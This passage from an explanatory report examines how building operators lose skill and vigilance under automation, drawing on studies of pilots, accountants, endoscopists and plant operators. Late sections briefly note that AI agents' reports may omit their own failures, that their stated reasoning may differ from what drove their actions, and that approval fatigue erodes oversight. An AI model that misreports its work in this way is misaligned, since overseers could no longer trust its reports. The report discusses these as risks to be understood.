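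If real operators forget this quickly, switching the software off for an occasional week won't keep them in practice, because most of the loss comes within two weeks of switching it back on. Strobhar suggested that an hour of manual running in a shift might work better, but he had no data on the right interval. Every hour without the software also costs the plant money.

The figures warrant caution because they come from the head of the body that paid for the study, who gave neither the number of students nor a margin of error. The students had also learned the task only three weeks earlier, and an operator who has run a column for 20 years probably forgets more slowly. Strobhar expects experienced operators to score higher but show the same pattern, as they have in other comparisons with students.

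Henry also measured the students' skill at controlling the column by hand, which building operators rarely need because a building has fallback control. Diagnosis matters much more in a building, and research on airline pilots has tested it separately from skill at the controls.

### What pilots keep and what they forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They still read their instruments and handled the controls fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the aids off.

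The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing, even though the correct one was printed on the chart.

The test closest to building work involved a faulty instrument. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warning system and made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the true altitude. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't checked. An operator who suspects a duct thermometer similarly has to find an independent reading before acting on the doubtful one. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments in their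 airline's training did no better. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

The experiment can't show that these pilots had once been better, because they hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers. However, in *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. They must once have met that standard, so some decline is likely. Gillen's result suggests weaker handling skills than Casner and colleagues found, though the studies used different manoeuvres and may have judged errors differently.

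Attention may explain part of the problem. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, and this accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the differences between pilots. The researchers think that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. That may be right, but pilots whose minds wander in the simulator may also make mistakes because they are distracted at the time, even if they have kept their skills.

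In a larger study, *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots fly an approach by hand. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul fleets with those from long-haul fleets, who make only a few flights a month. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the difference in performance. But it suggests that a building owner shouldn't rely on an operator's 30 years in the job as evidence of present skill. Some regulators outside the building industry already require recent practice.

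In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) compared eight current pilots with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for one to two years. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work appeared to fade more than other knowledge, and the ability to gather and combine information declined more than the ability to plan. The findings are tentative because the groups were small, and they concern absence from the job rather than automation. Still, they suggest that an operator who opens the optimiser's settings only once or twice a year may forget how the software works before forgetting other parts of the job.

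People may also avoid practice even when they have the chance. In a survey covered by Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots said they avoided flying by hand because they feared triggering alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. A building owner who treats every override as a mistake could discourage operators in the same way.

### An accounting firm that changed its software

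Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that used software to automate its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks things such as machinery and their declining value. The software worked well for years. After management replaced it with a less automated product, the accountants discovered that they could no longer do the work themselves.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. People rely on software because it works, so they pay less attention to what it does. They then get less practice, become worse at judging its results and have to rely on it more. One accountant told them that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." Staff and managers may not notice the loss while the software runs. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, described the system as "too perfect" in an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers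 warn that skill erosion caused by AI*.

This evidence comes from a real workplace over several years, which simulator studies can't provide. But it is a single case, which the researchers learned of because something had gone wrong, and they had to reconstruct the decline afterwards. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes similar results at an IT service firm that gave up fixed-assets software. Four of the same researchers wrote that paper, and it is probably about the same case, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

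The firm may still have been right to automate despite the loss of skill, because several years of savings could well outweigh a few difficult months. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks his team was caught off guard because it had become complacent.

Building teams also give up software that hasn't broken down, as the Las Vegas courthouse team did with its optimiser. The staff there had recently run the building without it. But after ten years with an optimiser, a team might have nobody who had ever chosen the building's start times or could tell whether the old schedules still made sense.

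### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Medicine has the most direct measurements of how people perform when an AI system is absent. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches a camera image of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before the introduction (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

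The doctors may have lost skill or become less attentive, but the patients in the two periods could also have differed, because they were not randomly assigned. Each period covered only three months, so a seasonal change could have affected the result too.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such decline. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

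| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial can't rule out a small loss. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent after adjustment for other factors. A decline that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

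One possible reason for the difference is that the AI didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. They probably also knew they would soon have to work without it. If this explains the difference, skill loss depends on how much of the task people hand over to the software. An operator who looks at the trends before reading the software's diagnosis would keep more skill than one who reads the diagnosis first.

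### Learning the work in the first place

In *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, Zugec, Burress and colleagues at Chevron write about refinery console operators, who run a plant from its control room. They explain that plant upsets have become less frequent and that newer operators get less time at the controls than experienced ones, so the newer operators have few chances to learn how to handle an upset. Chevron's remedy is a simulator programme in which operators practise during working hours on emergencies chosen by the company's experts. The article does not measure how much skill the newer operators lack or how much the simulator helps.

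Beginners who learn with AI don't always end up less skilled. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, using existing records, so the result could easily be due to other differences between them. It is still plausible, because a system that points out a missed polyp gives the trainee immediate feedback.

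FDD could teach a new building operator in a similar way. If the software flags a possible valve leak and Ben goes to feel the pipe, he learns what a leak looks like in the data and whether the software was right. He learns much less if the software sends the job straight to a contractor. Joona Ruissalo, another accounting researcher, told Athow that junior staff who mostly evaluate an AI's output have fewer problems to solve themselves.

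None of these studies tested building operators, so any estimate of how much skill operators lose relies on comparison with other jobs. The interviews with operators do suggest that many have gaps in their skills that automation didn't cause. The Danish respondents, for example, had patchy training in indoor climate. Operators can't lose skills they never learned, so Ben's problem may be more common in buildings than Asha's.

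### Why a sensible owner lets skill lapse

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show with a mathematical model that a careful manager who foresees skill loss may still choose it. The skill they study is verification capacity, people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker. In a building, the checker could be FDD software and the error a leaking heating valve.

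The model treats detection as a matter of how much evidence is available. Some evidence is obvious to anyone, some takes skill to see, and the checker supplies the rest:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

Here d′ measures how well the people and the checker together can tell a faulty case from a healthy one. If they raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of healthy cases, then

share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

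where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The owner pays for practice and training, and also bears the harm from missed errors. The checker is out of action for 20 per cent of the time in the long run, and the owner knows this. Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training would keep the total cost lowest.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
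|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The formula shows why the owner with the strong checker stops paying for practice. Basic evidence contributes 0.25, the strong checker 16 and human skill 0.48, for a total of 16.73. This gives a d′ of about 4.09 and a detection rate of 99.3 per cent. Raising human skill to 5.12 would bring detection to about 99.9 per cent, or roughly six more errors caught in every thousand. With the weak checker, which contributes only 2.25, the same increase in skill would raise detection from about 53 to 87 per cent. The extra skill is therefore worth paying for in the building with the weak checker, but it adds almost nothing in the other building until the strong checker fails.

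When the automation fails, the 16 drops out of the sum, leaving 0.73. The staff then catch 21.5 per cent of errors, not much better than the 12.6 per cent untrained people would catch. They improve quickly because the owner starts rebuilding their skill at once.

The owner with the strong checker still does better overall, missing 8.8 per cent of errors in the long run against 15.0 per cent with the weak one, so Gan and Gan don't call the choice a mistake. It becomes a problem if errors during an outage are especially harmful, or if the owner doesn't bear all the harm. With the medium checker, an owner who bears only 30 per cent of the harm keeps so little skill that the detection rate at the start of an outage falls from 50 to 23 per cent. A landlord whose tenants pay the energy bills is in a similar position, because a leaking heating valve costs the landlord very little.

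Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so their figure of 21.5 per cent of faults caught is not a prediction for real buildings. They also assume that the software reduces the need for human skill. FDD may sometimes increase that need, since a long list of possible faults is most useful to someone who can tell which ones matter. Lists as long as those Crowe and colleagues found would also give the people investigating them plenty of practice. Skill is more likely to lapse where the software diagnoses and corrects the faults as well. Finally, Gan and Gan assume that everyone knows when the checker has stopped working, so their model leaves out people who keep trusting a faulty one.

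### How much skill to hold in reserve

An owner might plan to retrain the staff if the software ever fails. Gan and Gan show with a short calculation why that may be too late. Suppose catching enough faults without the software takes a skill level of 1. The staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and training that starts when the software fails first helps four periods later. If they begin at exactly 1, their skill at the next three checks is

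0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729

which is too low each time. To still have 1 at the last of these checks, they need a starting stock S such that

S × 0.9³ = 1, so S = 1 ÷ 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The owner therefore needs about 37 per cent more skill than the minimum on the day the software fails. Skill here measures how well people detect faults, so this doesn't mean 37 per cent more staff. The longer training takes to help, the larger the reserve must be. If it took eight periods, the owner would need 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times the minimum.

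The calculation assumes that people lose the same proportion of their remaining skill in every period, but the Lamar students' performance stopped falling after two weeks. If operators follow that pattern, the reserve stops growing once their skill levels off, and a long delay is less of a problem than the formula suggests.

Owners can also shorten the delay. Trainees who are close to finishing count towards the reserve, and a contractor who can come the next day may remove most of the need for a reserve. Relying on contractors works less well if a software vendor's failure affects hundreds of buildings at once and all their owners call the same few.

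Another option is to investigate more doubtful cases while the software is down. In Gan and Gan's illustration, accepting false alarms in 20 per cent of healthy cases instead of 5 per cent raises the detection rate of the strong checker's staff from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. In a building, technicians would have to inspect more equipment that turns out to be fine, which is affordable for a week or two. Maintaining enough skill to catch at least half the errors at the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate would add about 15 per cent to that owner's costs.

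To use any of these sums, an owner has to know how skilled the operators are. Gan and Gan recommend testing people without the checker on a mixture of known errors and sound cases. A building version could use stored readings from 100 air-handling units with confirmed faults and 100 without. If an operator flags 70 of the faulty units and 20 of the healthy ones, then

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.52 + 0.84 ≈ 1.37

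where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Subtracting the score for healthy units matters because an operator who flagged everything would otherwise appear perfect. A test of this size measures d′ to within about 0.4 either way, so it could reveal a large loss of skill but not a slight one.

If operators take the test before the software arrives and again two years later, a drop in score suggests that they have forgotten the skill, while two low scores suggest that they never had it. An owner could also give operators records from a building they haven't visited for months, first without and then with a list of recent repairs and overrides. If the list greatly improves their diagnoses, a better handover will help them more than another course.

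## Whether people notice when the automation is wrong

Skill helps only if the operator realises that something is wrong. Suppose a faulty thermometer leads an optimiser to overcool one floor of an office for a week. An operator who knows how to check a thermometer may still not check this one. They may have stopped paying attention to a screen where little happens, stopped checking software that has been right for two years, or accepted its explanation that the floor needs extra cooling because of the afternoon sun. Psychologists have studied these failures, though mostly in laboratories and flight simulators. They have also studied the opposite mistake of rejecting software that works well.

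### Watching a screen where little happens

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. He wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had servicemen watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face one step a second, and report whenever it jumped two steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

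Boredom may be only part of the explanation. In a more recent experiment, people spent 40 minutes in a simulated, partly automated car, watching for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and did worse when they had more to monitor. They also reported high workload and stress, so watching automation can be tiring even when the person appears to be doing nothing.

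These results probably exaggerate the problem for most buildings. Mackworth's double jump was over in a second, whereas a valve that sticks at 3:00 is still stuck at 8:00, and the BAS has stored the readings. An operator could find the stuck valve by checking the trends carefully once a day. An analyst in a remote centre who spends a whole shift watching alarms from 80 buildings does something much closer to the task Mackworth tested.

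### Trusting a system that is usually right

Operators usually have other work to do while the automation runs. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993) tested that situation with 40 people, who each completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

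People detected only about a third of the malfunctions their automated system missed when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures well with either system. This lack of checking, which the researchers called complacency, therefore seems to depend on having other tasks, as building operators nearly always do. An optimiser that has behaved the same way for two years is also much more like the constant system than the changing one.

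Practice may do little to help operators notice when the automation is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

Not checking the automation is often sensible, even though the word "complacency" makes it sound like a fault of character. Google's cooling software could make 288 recommendations a day, and spending five minutes on each would take exactly 24 hours. If one setting in 1,000 were seriously wrong, an operator would do about 83 hours of checking for every error found. Nobody will work like that for long, so an owner who wants operators to check the software has to choose the few decisions worth checking.

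People can also miss a problem because they rely on an alarm that fails to sound. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet tried to take off from Detroit with the wing flaps wrongly set. They had not checked the flaps, and the system that should have warned them had failed. The plane crashed, and only one person on board survived. Building operators risk far less, but they can make the same mistake if they assume that an empty fault list means the plant has no faults. The list may be empty because the FDD software has lost its connection to the BAS.

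### Losing track of the plant

Someone who hasn't been checking will also know less when they have to act. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. The engineer Mica Endsley, who did much of the early research, automated a navigation task in one experiment and then made the software fail. People with less situation awareness took longer to decide, and those who had kept more control over the task lost less situation awareness.

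*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten ways of dividing a task between person and computer. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation handed control back to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze at random moments so that the researchers could ask the student what was happening.

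Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out, and with fewer when they and the computer worked out the strategy together. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which probably describes the same experiment, found that people recovered worse from a failure if the automation had taken over carrying out the task. The help that improved ordinary performance could therefore make a failure harder to deal with.

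Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments. More automation generally went with better routine performance and less work for the operator, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after the automation failed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation with the degree of automation averaged 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure.

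The effect was much stronger, at −0.90, where automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. An optimiser that changes a building's water temperature by itself chooses actions, whereas FDD that reports a probable leak only analyses information. The −0.90 deserves caution because it appears to rest on only two papers, one of which is *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Most of the 18 experiments also used students as participants.

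Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had professional operators run test procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator with varying amounts of help from software. A valve then failed to close. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling the failure.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was the wrong kind of failure, because the valve was part of the plant and the software helping the operators kept working. They add that each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and that operators did report feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. They accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to real control rooms.

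Their objection is fair, but the nuclear result is still useful to a building owner. When a valve seizes or a fan belt breaks while the software is running normally, more automation may do no harm or may even help. The lumberjack effect applies when the software itself fails or gives wrong advice. It matters less in a building with good fallback control, because nobody has to take over the valves by hand, though somebody still has to work out what the optimiser was doing before it stopped.

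### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight against other evidence. It leads people to miss problems that the computer doesn't report and to follow incorrect advice. The 2010 review found automation bias in experts, beginners and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Recent experiments with AI suggest that people follow wrong advice less often than one might expect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at the US military academy at West Point made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

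*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected their own error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not raise the rate, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

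The seven per cent is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the chance of being misled by wrong advice must have been higher. When the experts crossed the threshold on the AI's advice, they were wrong more often than right, so they would have done slightly better on this measure by never switching.

In both experiments, people also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. This probably made them less likely to accept its errors, since people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Building operators usually see the software's diagnosis first. If it reports a leaking valve, they then look at the readings with a leaking valve in mind.

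Motivation seems to matter too. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. When experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. A building operator who will have to deal with complaints if the automation's advice is wrong has a good reason to examine it, at least when there is time.

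The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable attitude to AI. Building operators who can accept a diagnosis with one click but have to climb to the roof to disprove it will accept many wrong ones.

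### AI advice in a control room

Few experiments have tested AI advice in anything like a plant control room. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through several disturbances, some with AI support and some without. The AI detected abnormal conditions and recommended actions with specific values, which it updated as the plant changed. People with AI support performed better and reported a lower workload.

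The effect on situation awareness is less clear. The paper reports an increase in its abstract, but its introduction warns of a possible reduction and of over-reliance. Both could be true if the advice drew people's attention to the right part of the plant but left them less aware of the rest. Comparing people with and without good advice can't show how many would have noticed bad advice. An owner choosing a diagnostic agent would need a test that includes some deliberately wrong diagnoses.

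Abbas and colleagues also trained software to predict, from the plant's data and the operators' actions, whether a person would cope with a disturbance. Its predictions were correct 95.8 per cent of the time. Software might therefore be able to detect when the operator supervising it is struggling, though the study included so few people and scenarios that the result may not hold in a real plant.

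AI agents add another difficulty because they repeatedly ask for permission as they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who keep approving such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. An agent also produces plans, reasoning and messages faster than anyone can read them, and its report may omit its own failures. The paper bases its argument on other people's research, much of it about programmers, so it doesn't show how quickly building operators would tire. But an operator asked to approve 60 setpoint changes a day will probably approve them all, including any that are wrong.

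### Why most alarms can be false

Alarms are meant to spare people from constant watching. They do so only if people believe them, and a fairly accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one check in 1,000 concerns a real fault, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of faults but also flags 2 per cent of healthy cases. In 100,000 checks, there are 100 faults and 99,900 healthy cases:

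real faults flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

healthy cases flagged = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

More than 95 per cent of the alarms are false because healthy cases far outnumber faults. At 20 minutes per alarm, an operator would spend more than seven hours investigating alarms for each real fault found. A detector that caught every fault would raise the share of real alarms only to 4.8 per cent. Cutting the proportion of healthy cases wrongly flagged from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise the share of real alarms to 32 per cent.

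A building automation system that tests 1,000 readings every 15 minutes makes 96,000 checks a day, so the example is close to one day of checks in one building. In practice a lasting fault would set off the same alarm repeatedly, and a well-configured system would group the repeats.

The security system at Nvidia's headquarters had a similar proportion of false alarms, at 90 to 95 per cent. Yet the heating and cooling fault reports that Crowe and colleagues studied seemed generally accurate. The difference may lie mainly in how common the faults are. If the 40 per cent of air-handling units with a reported fault on any given day really were faulty, the detector from the example would do far better:

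share of alarms that are real = (0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.02) ≈ 97%

Building systems can overload operators with true reports as well as false alarms. A security system may send hundreds of false alarms, while fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software may send hundreds of true reports, far more than anyone has time to deal with. An operator may ignore both. Better detection would solve the problem of false alarms, but someone would still have to rank the real faults and hire people to repair them.

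Ignoring alarms that are mostly false also works well for a long time. An operator who dismissed every alarm in the first example would be right 19 times out of 20, and would seldom find out about the real fault they had missed, because many faults leave the rooms comfortable.

### Why operators switch an optimiser off

People who have learned to ignore a system's alarms are unlikely to trust it to run the plant. Zech and colleagues, who work on AI control at universities in Innsbruck and Burgenland, reported in August 2026 that operators often disable AI control systems after a bad experience. They drew this from two Austrian projects, one using reinforcement learning to run heating, cooling and lighting, including in a university building, and the other using a digital twin to adjust the BAS. Occupants complain when lights flicker or temperatures swing. Engineers can correct the fault,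 but the damage to trust remains, and even an optimiser that did well in tests saves nothing if someone has switched it off.

Zech and colleagues present this as a reflection on their projects, not as a formal study. They don't count how many operators switched a system off, or for how long. Some of the distrust may have been deserved, since early experiments that looked promising in simulation did less well than expected in the real building. The Las Vegas courthouse team also had good reasons to give up its optimiser, because complaints had increased and the saving was small.

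It may seem unreasonable to give up on a system after one bad day, but a simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose an operator is 90 per cent sure that a new optimiser is sound. A sound one causes a bad day once in 200 days, and an unsound one once in 20. The odds that it is sound start at 9 to 1. A bad day is ten times as likely with an unsound system, so after the first one the odds become

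9 × (1/200) ÷ (1/20) = 0.9

or 0.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 47 per cent. Good days restore confidence much more slowly, because both kinds of system have plenty of them. Each good day multiplies the odds by only 0.995 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.047. It would take 50 good days in a row to bring the operator back to 90 per cent.

If the operator switches the optimiser off, those 50 days never happen. Operators who wrongly trust a system will eventually discover its faults, at least if the faults affect comfort, but they can't learn that a system works while it is switched off. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever bad days are rare with a sound system and clearly more common with an unsound one. The operator's confidence could recover faster if engineers showed convincingly what had gone wrong and why it could not happen again.

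Operators also see an optimiser's failures more clearly than its successes. People call within minutes when the lobby is cold, while an 8 per cent energy saving appears on a bill that the operator may never see. The operator takes the calls and perhaps the blame, and somebody else gets the credit for the saving. People also tend to lose trust quickly when a system fails at something they would have found easy. An operator who has opened the same building for ten years knows that the lobby needs heat early on a Monday in January, and may reasonably doubt the software's other decisions if it gets this wrong.

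It is hard to say whether owners lose more when operators trust automation too much or too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. If operators behave the same way, rejecting good advice may be the more common mistake in buildings. But rejecting a better start time wastes a little energy each day, whereas accepting a wrong diagnosis might mean replacing a working pump while the real fault continues.

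### Whether explanations help

Zech and colleagues regard explanations as a condition for using AI in buildings. A facility manager who doesn't understand a decision can't confidently override it or justify it to the owner. They prefer control methods simple enough to understand directly, because explanations that a second program produces afterwards only approximate what the controller did. They add that occupants need different explanations than engineers do, such as a plain-language summary.

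Explanations probably make people more willing to use a system. Owners also need people to trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong, and explanations don't reliably achieve that. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people classified reviews and answered questions from a law-school entrance test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

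Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had more success in 2023 with mazes. When a maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. The two results are compatible because someone reading an argument about a law question still has to do most of the reasoning to check it, whereas someone shown a route through a maze can trace it and see whether it hits a wall.

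The same difference matters in a building. Suppose the optimiser increases the cooling on the fourth floor because of the faulty thermometer. Its display might attribute the change to afternoon sun warming the west side. The operator can't easily test that explanation, and it sounds right, so it will probably increase their trust in a bad decision. If the display instead shows that one thermometer reads 3 °C higher than its four neighbours and that the decision depends on that reading, the operator can check the room with a portable thermometer in ten minutes.

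Language models make the first kind of explanation very easy to produce. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers likewise treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent's stated reasoning may also differ from what drove its actions. For example, the language model that diagnosed air-handling faults almost perfectly sometimes identified the right fault but gave the wrong cause. A technician who found the fault the model had identified would have good reason to believe the stated cause as well, even when it was wrong.

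## How long a building gives people to respond when control fails

A technician who acts on a wrong diagnosis can usually try again, provided the rooms stay usable in the meantime. Whether a building needs a skilled person nearby therefore depends on how quickly conditions become harmful after a failure, compared with how quickly people can put it right. The journey to the site is only part of the delay:

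response time = time to notice + time to arrive + time to diagnose + time to repair or work around the fault

If harm takes longer than this to occur, a technician on call in another town is enough. If it comes sooner, the owner has to keep staff closer, let automation act first, or slow the harm.

### An office on a winter night

When its heating stops, a building loses heat fastest at the start and more slowly as it approaches the outdoor temperature:

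T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out) × e^(−t/τ)

Here T_0 is the indoor temperature when the heating fails, T_out is the outdoor temperature and t is the time since the failure. The time constant τ is the building's heat capacity divided by its heat-loss rate. Take an office that has to lose 140 kWh of heat to cool by 1 °C, and that loses 5 kW for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors:

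τ = 140 ÷ 5 = 28 hours

If the office starts at 21 °C, the outdoor temperature is 0 °C, and no people or computers are giving off heat, then after four hours

T(4) = 0 + 21 × e^(−4/28) ≈ 18.2 °C

The office takes about 7.6 hours to reach 16 °C and about 40 hours to reach 5 °C, when frozen pipes become a concern. If a technician takes four hours to arrive and fix the boiler, the building will be chilly but undamaged. If nobody notices the failure for a 60-hour weekend, the office falls to about 2.5 °C, so even a building that cools slowly needs somebody to receive its alarms.

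The time left to respond also depends on which alarm is used. If the BAS sends a warning only when the rooms reach 18 °C, more than four hours have already passed. An alarm on the boiler itself would let people use those hours to respond. The building also cools faster if the supply fan keeps bringing in cold air. If this doubles the heat-loss rate, τ halves to 14 hours and the office is below 16 °C after four hours. Fallback control can prevent this without a person by stopping the fan and closing the outdoor damper.

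The formula assumes the whole building is at one temperature, but the air cools faster than the concrete, and a pipe in an outside wall can freeze while most rooms are well above 0 °C. Colder weather also leaves less time to respond. At −10 °C outside, the office cools to 5 °C in about 20 hours. Zech and colleagues still describe frozen pipes and equipment fires as rare, and credit safety interlocks and building codes as well as the heat stored in the structure.

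### A server room

A room full of computers has the opposite problem, because it keeps producing heat after the cooling stops. Consider 100 kW of computers in a room with 500 m³ of air. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, and a kilogram needs about 1 kJ to warm by 1 °C:

heat capacity of the air = 500 × 1.2 × 1 = 600 kJ/°C

rate of warming = 100 kJ/s ÷ 600 kJ/°C ≈ 0.17 °C a second, or 10 °C a minute

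Starting at 24 °C, the air would pass 40 °C in less than two minutes. Real rooms warm more slowly because the servers, racks and floor also absorb heat. Ten one-tonne racks, made mostly of metal, would add about 5,000 kJ/°C. If everything warmed together, the temperature would rise by about 1.1 °C a minute, and the room would take 15 minutes to reach 40 °C. But metal absorbs heat from the air only once the air is hotter than the metal, so the air warms first and the actual time would be between two and 15 minutes.

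Cold weather does little to cool the room. If the walls and roof lose 1 kW per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, the room has to be 100 °C hotter than the outdoors before they lose heat as fast as the computers produce it. A tank holding five cubic metres of chilled water helps much more, because it can absorb all 100 kW of the computers' heat for about 21 minutes while warming by 6 °C, as long as the pumps and fans still have power.

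The time available is shrinking in some data centres as racks draw more power. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that the typical load averaged more than 11 kW per rack across the sites surveyed, up from 9 kW a year earlier. A few sites with very dense racks account for most of that rise, and without them the average is 7.8 kW. These sites have the least time to respond. Robb (2026) notes in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* that even a brief interruption in liquid-cooled racks of AI chips can force the computers to slow down or switch off.

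### Failures sorted by speed

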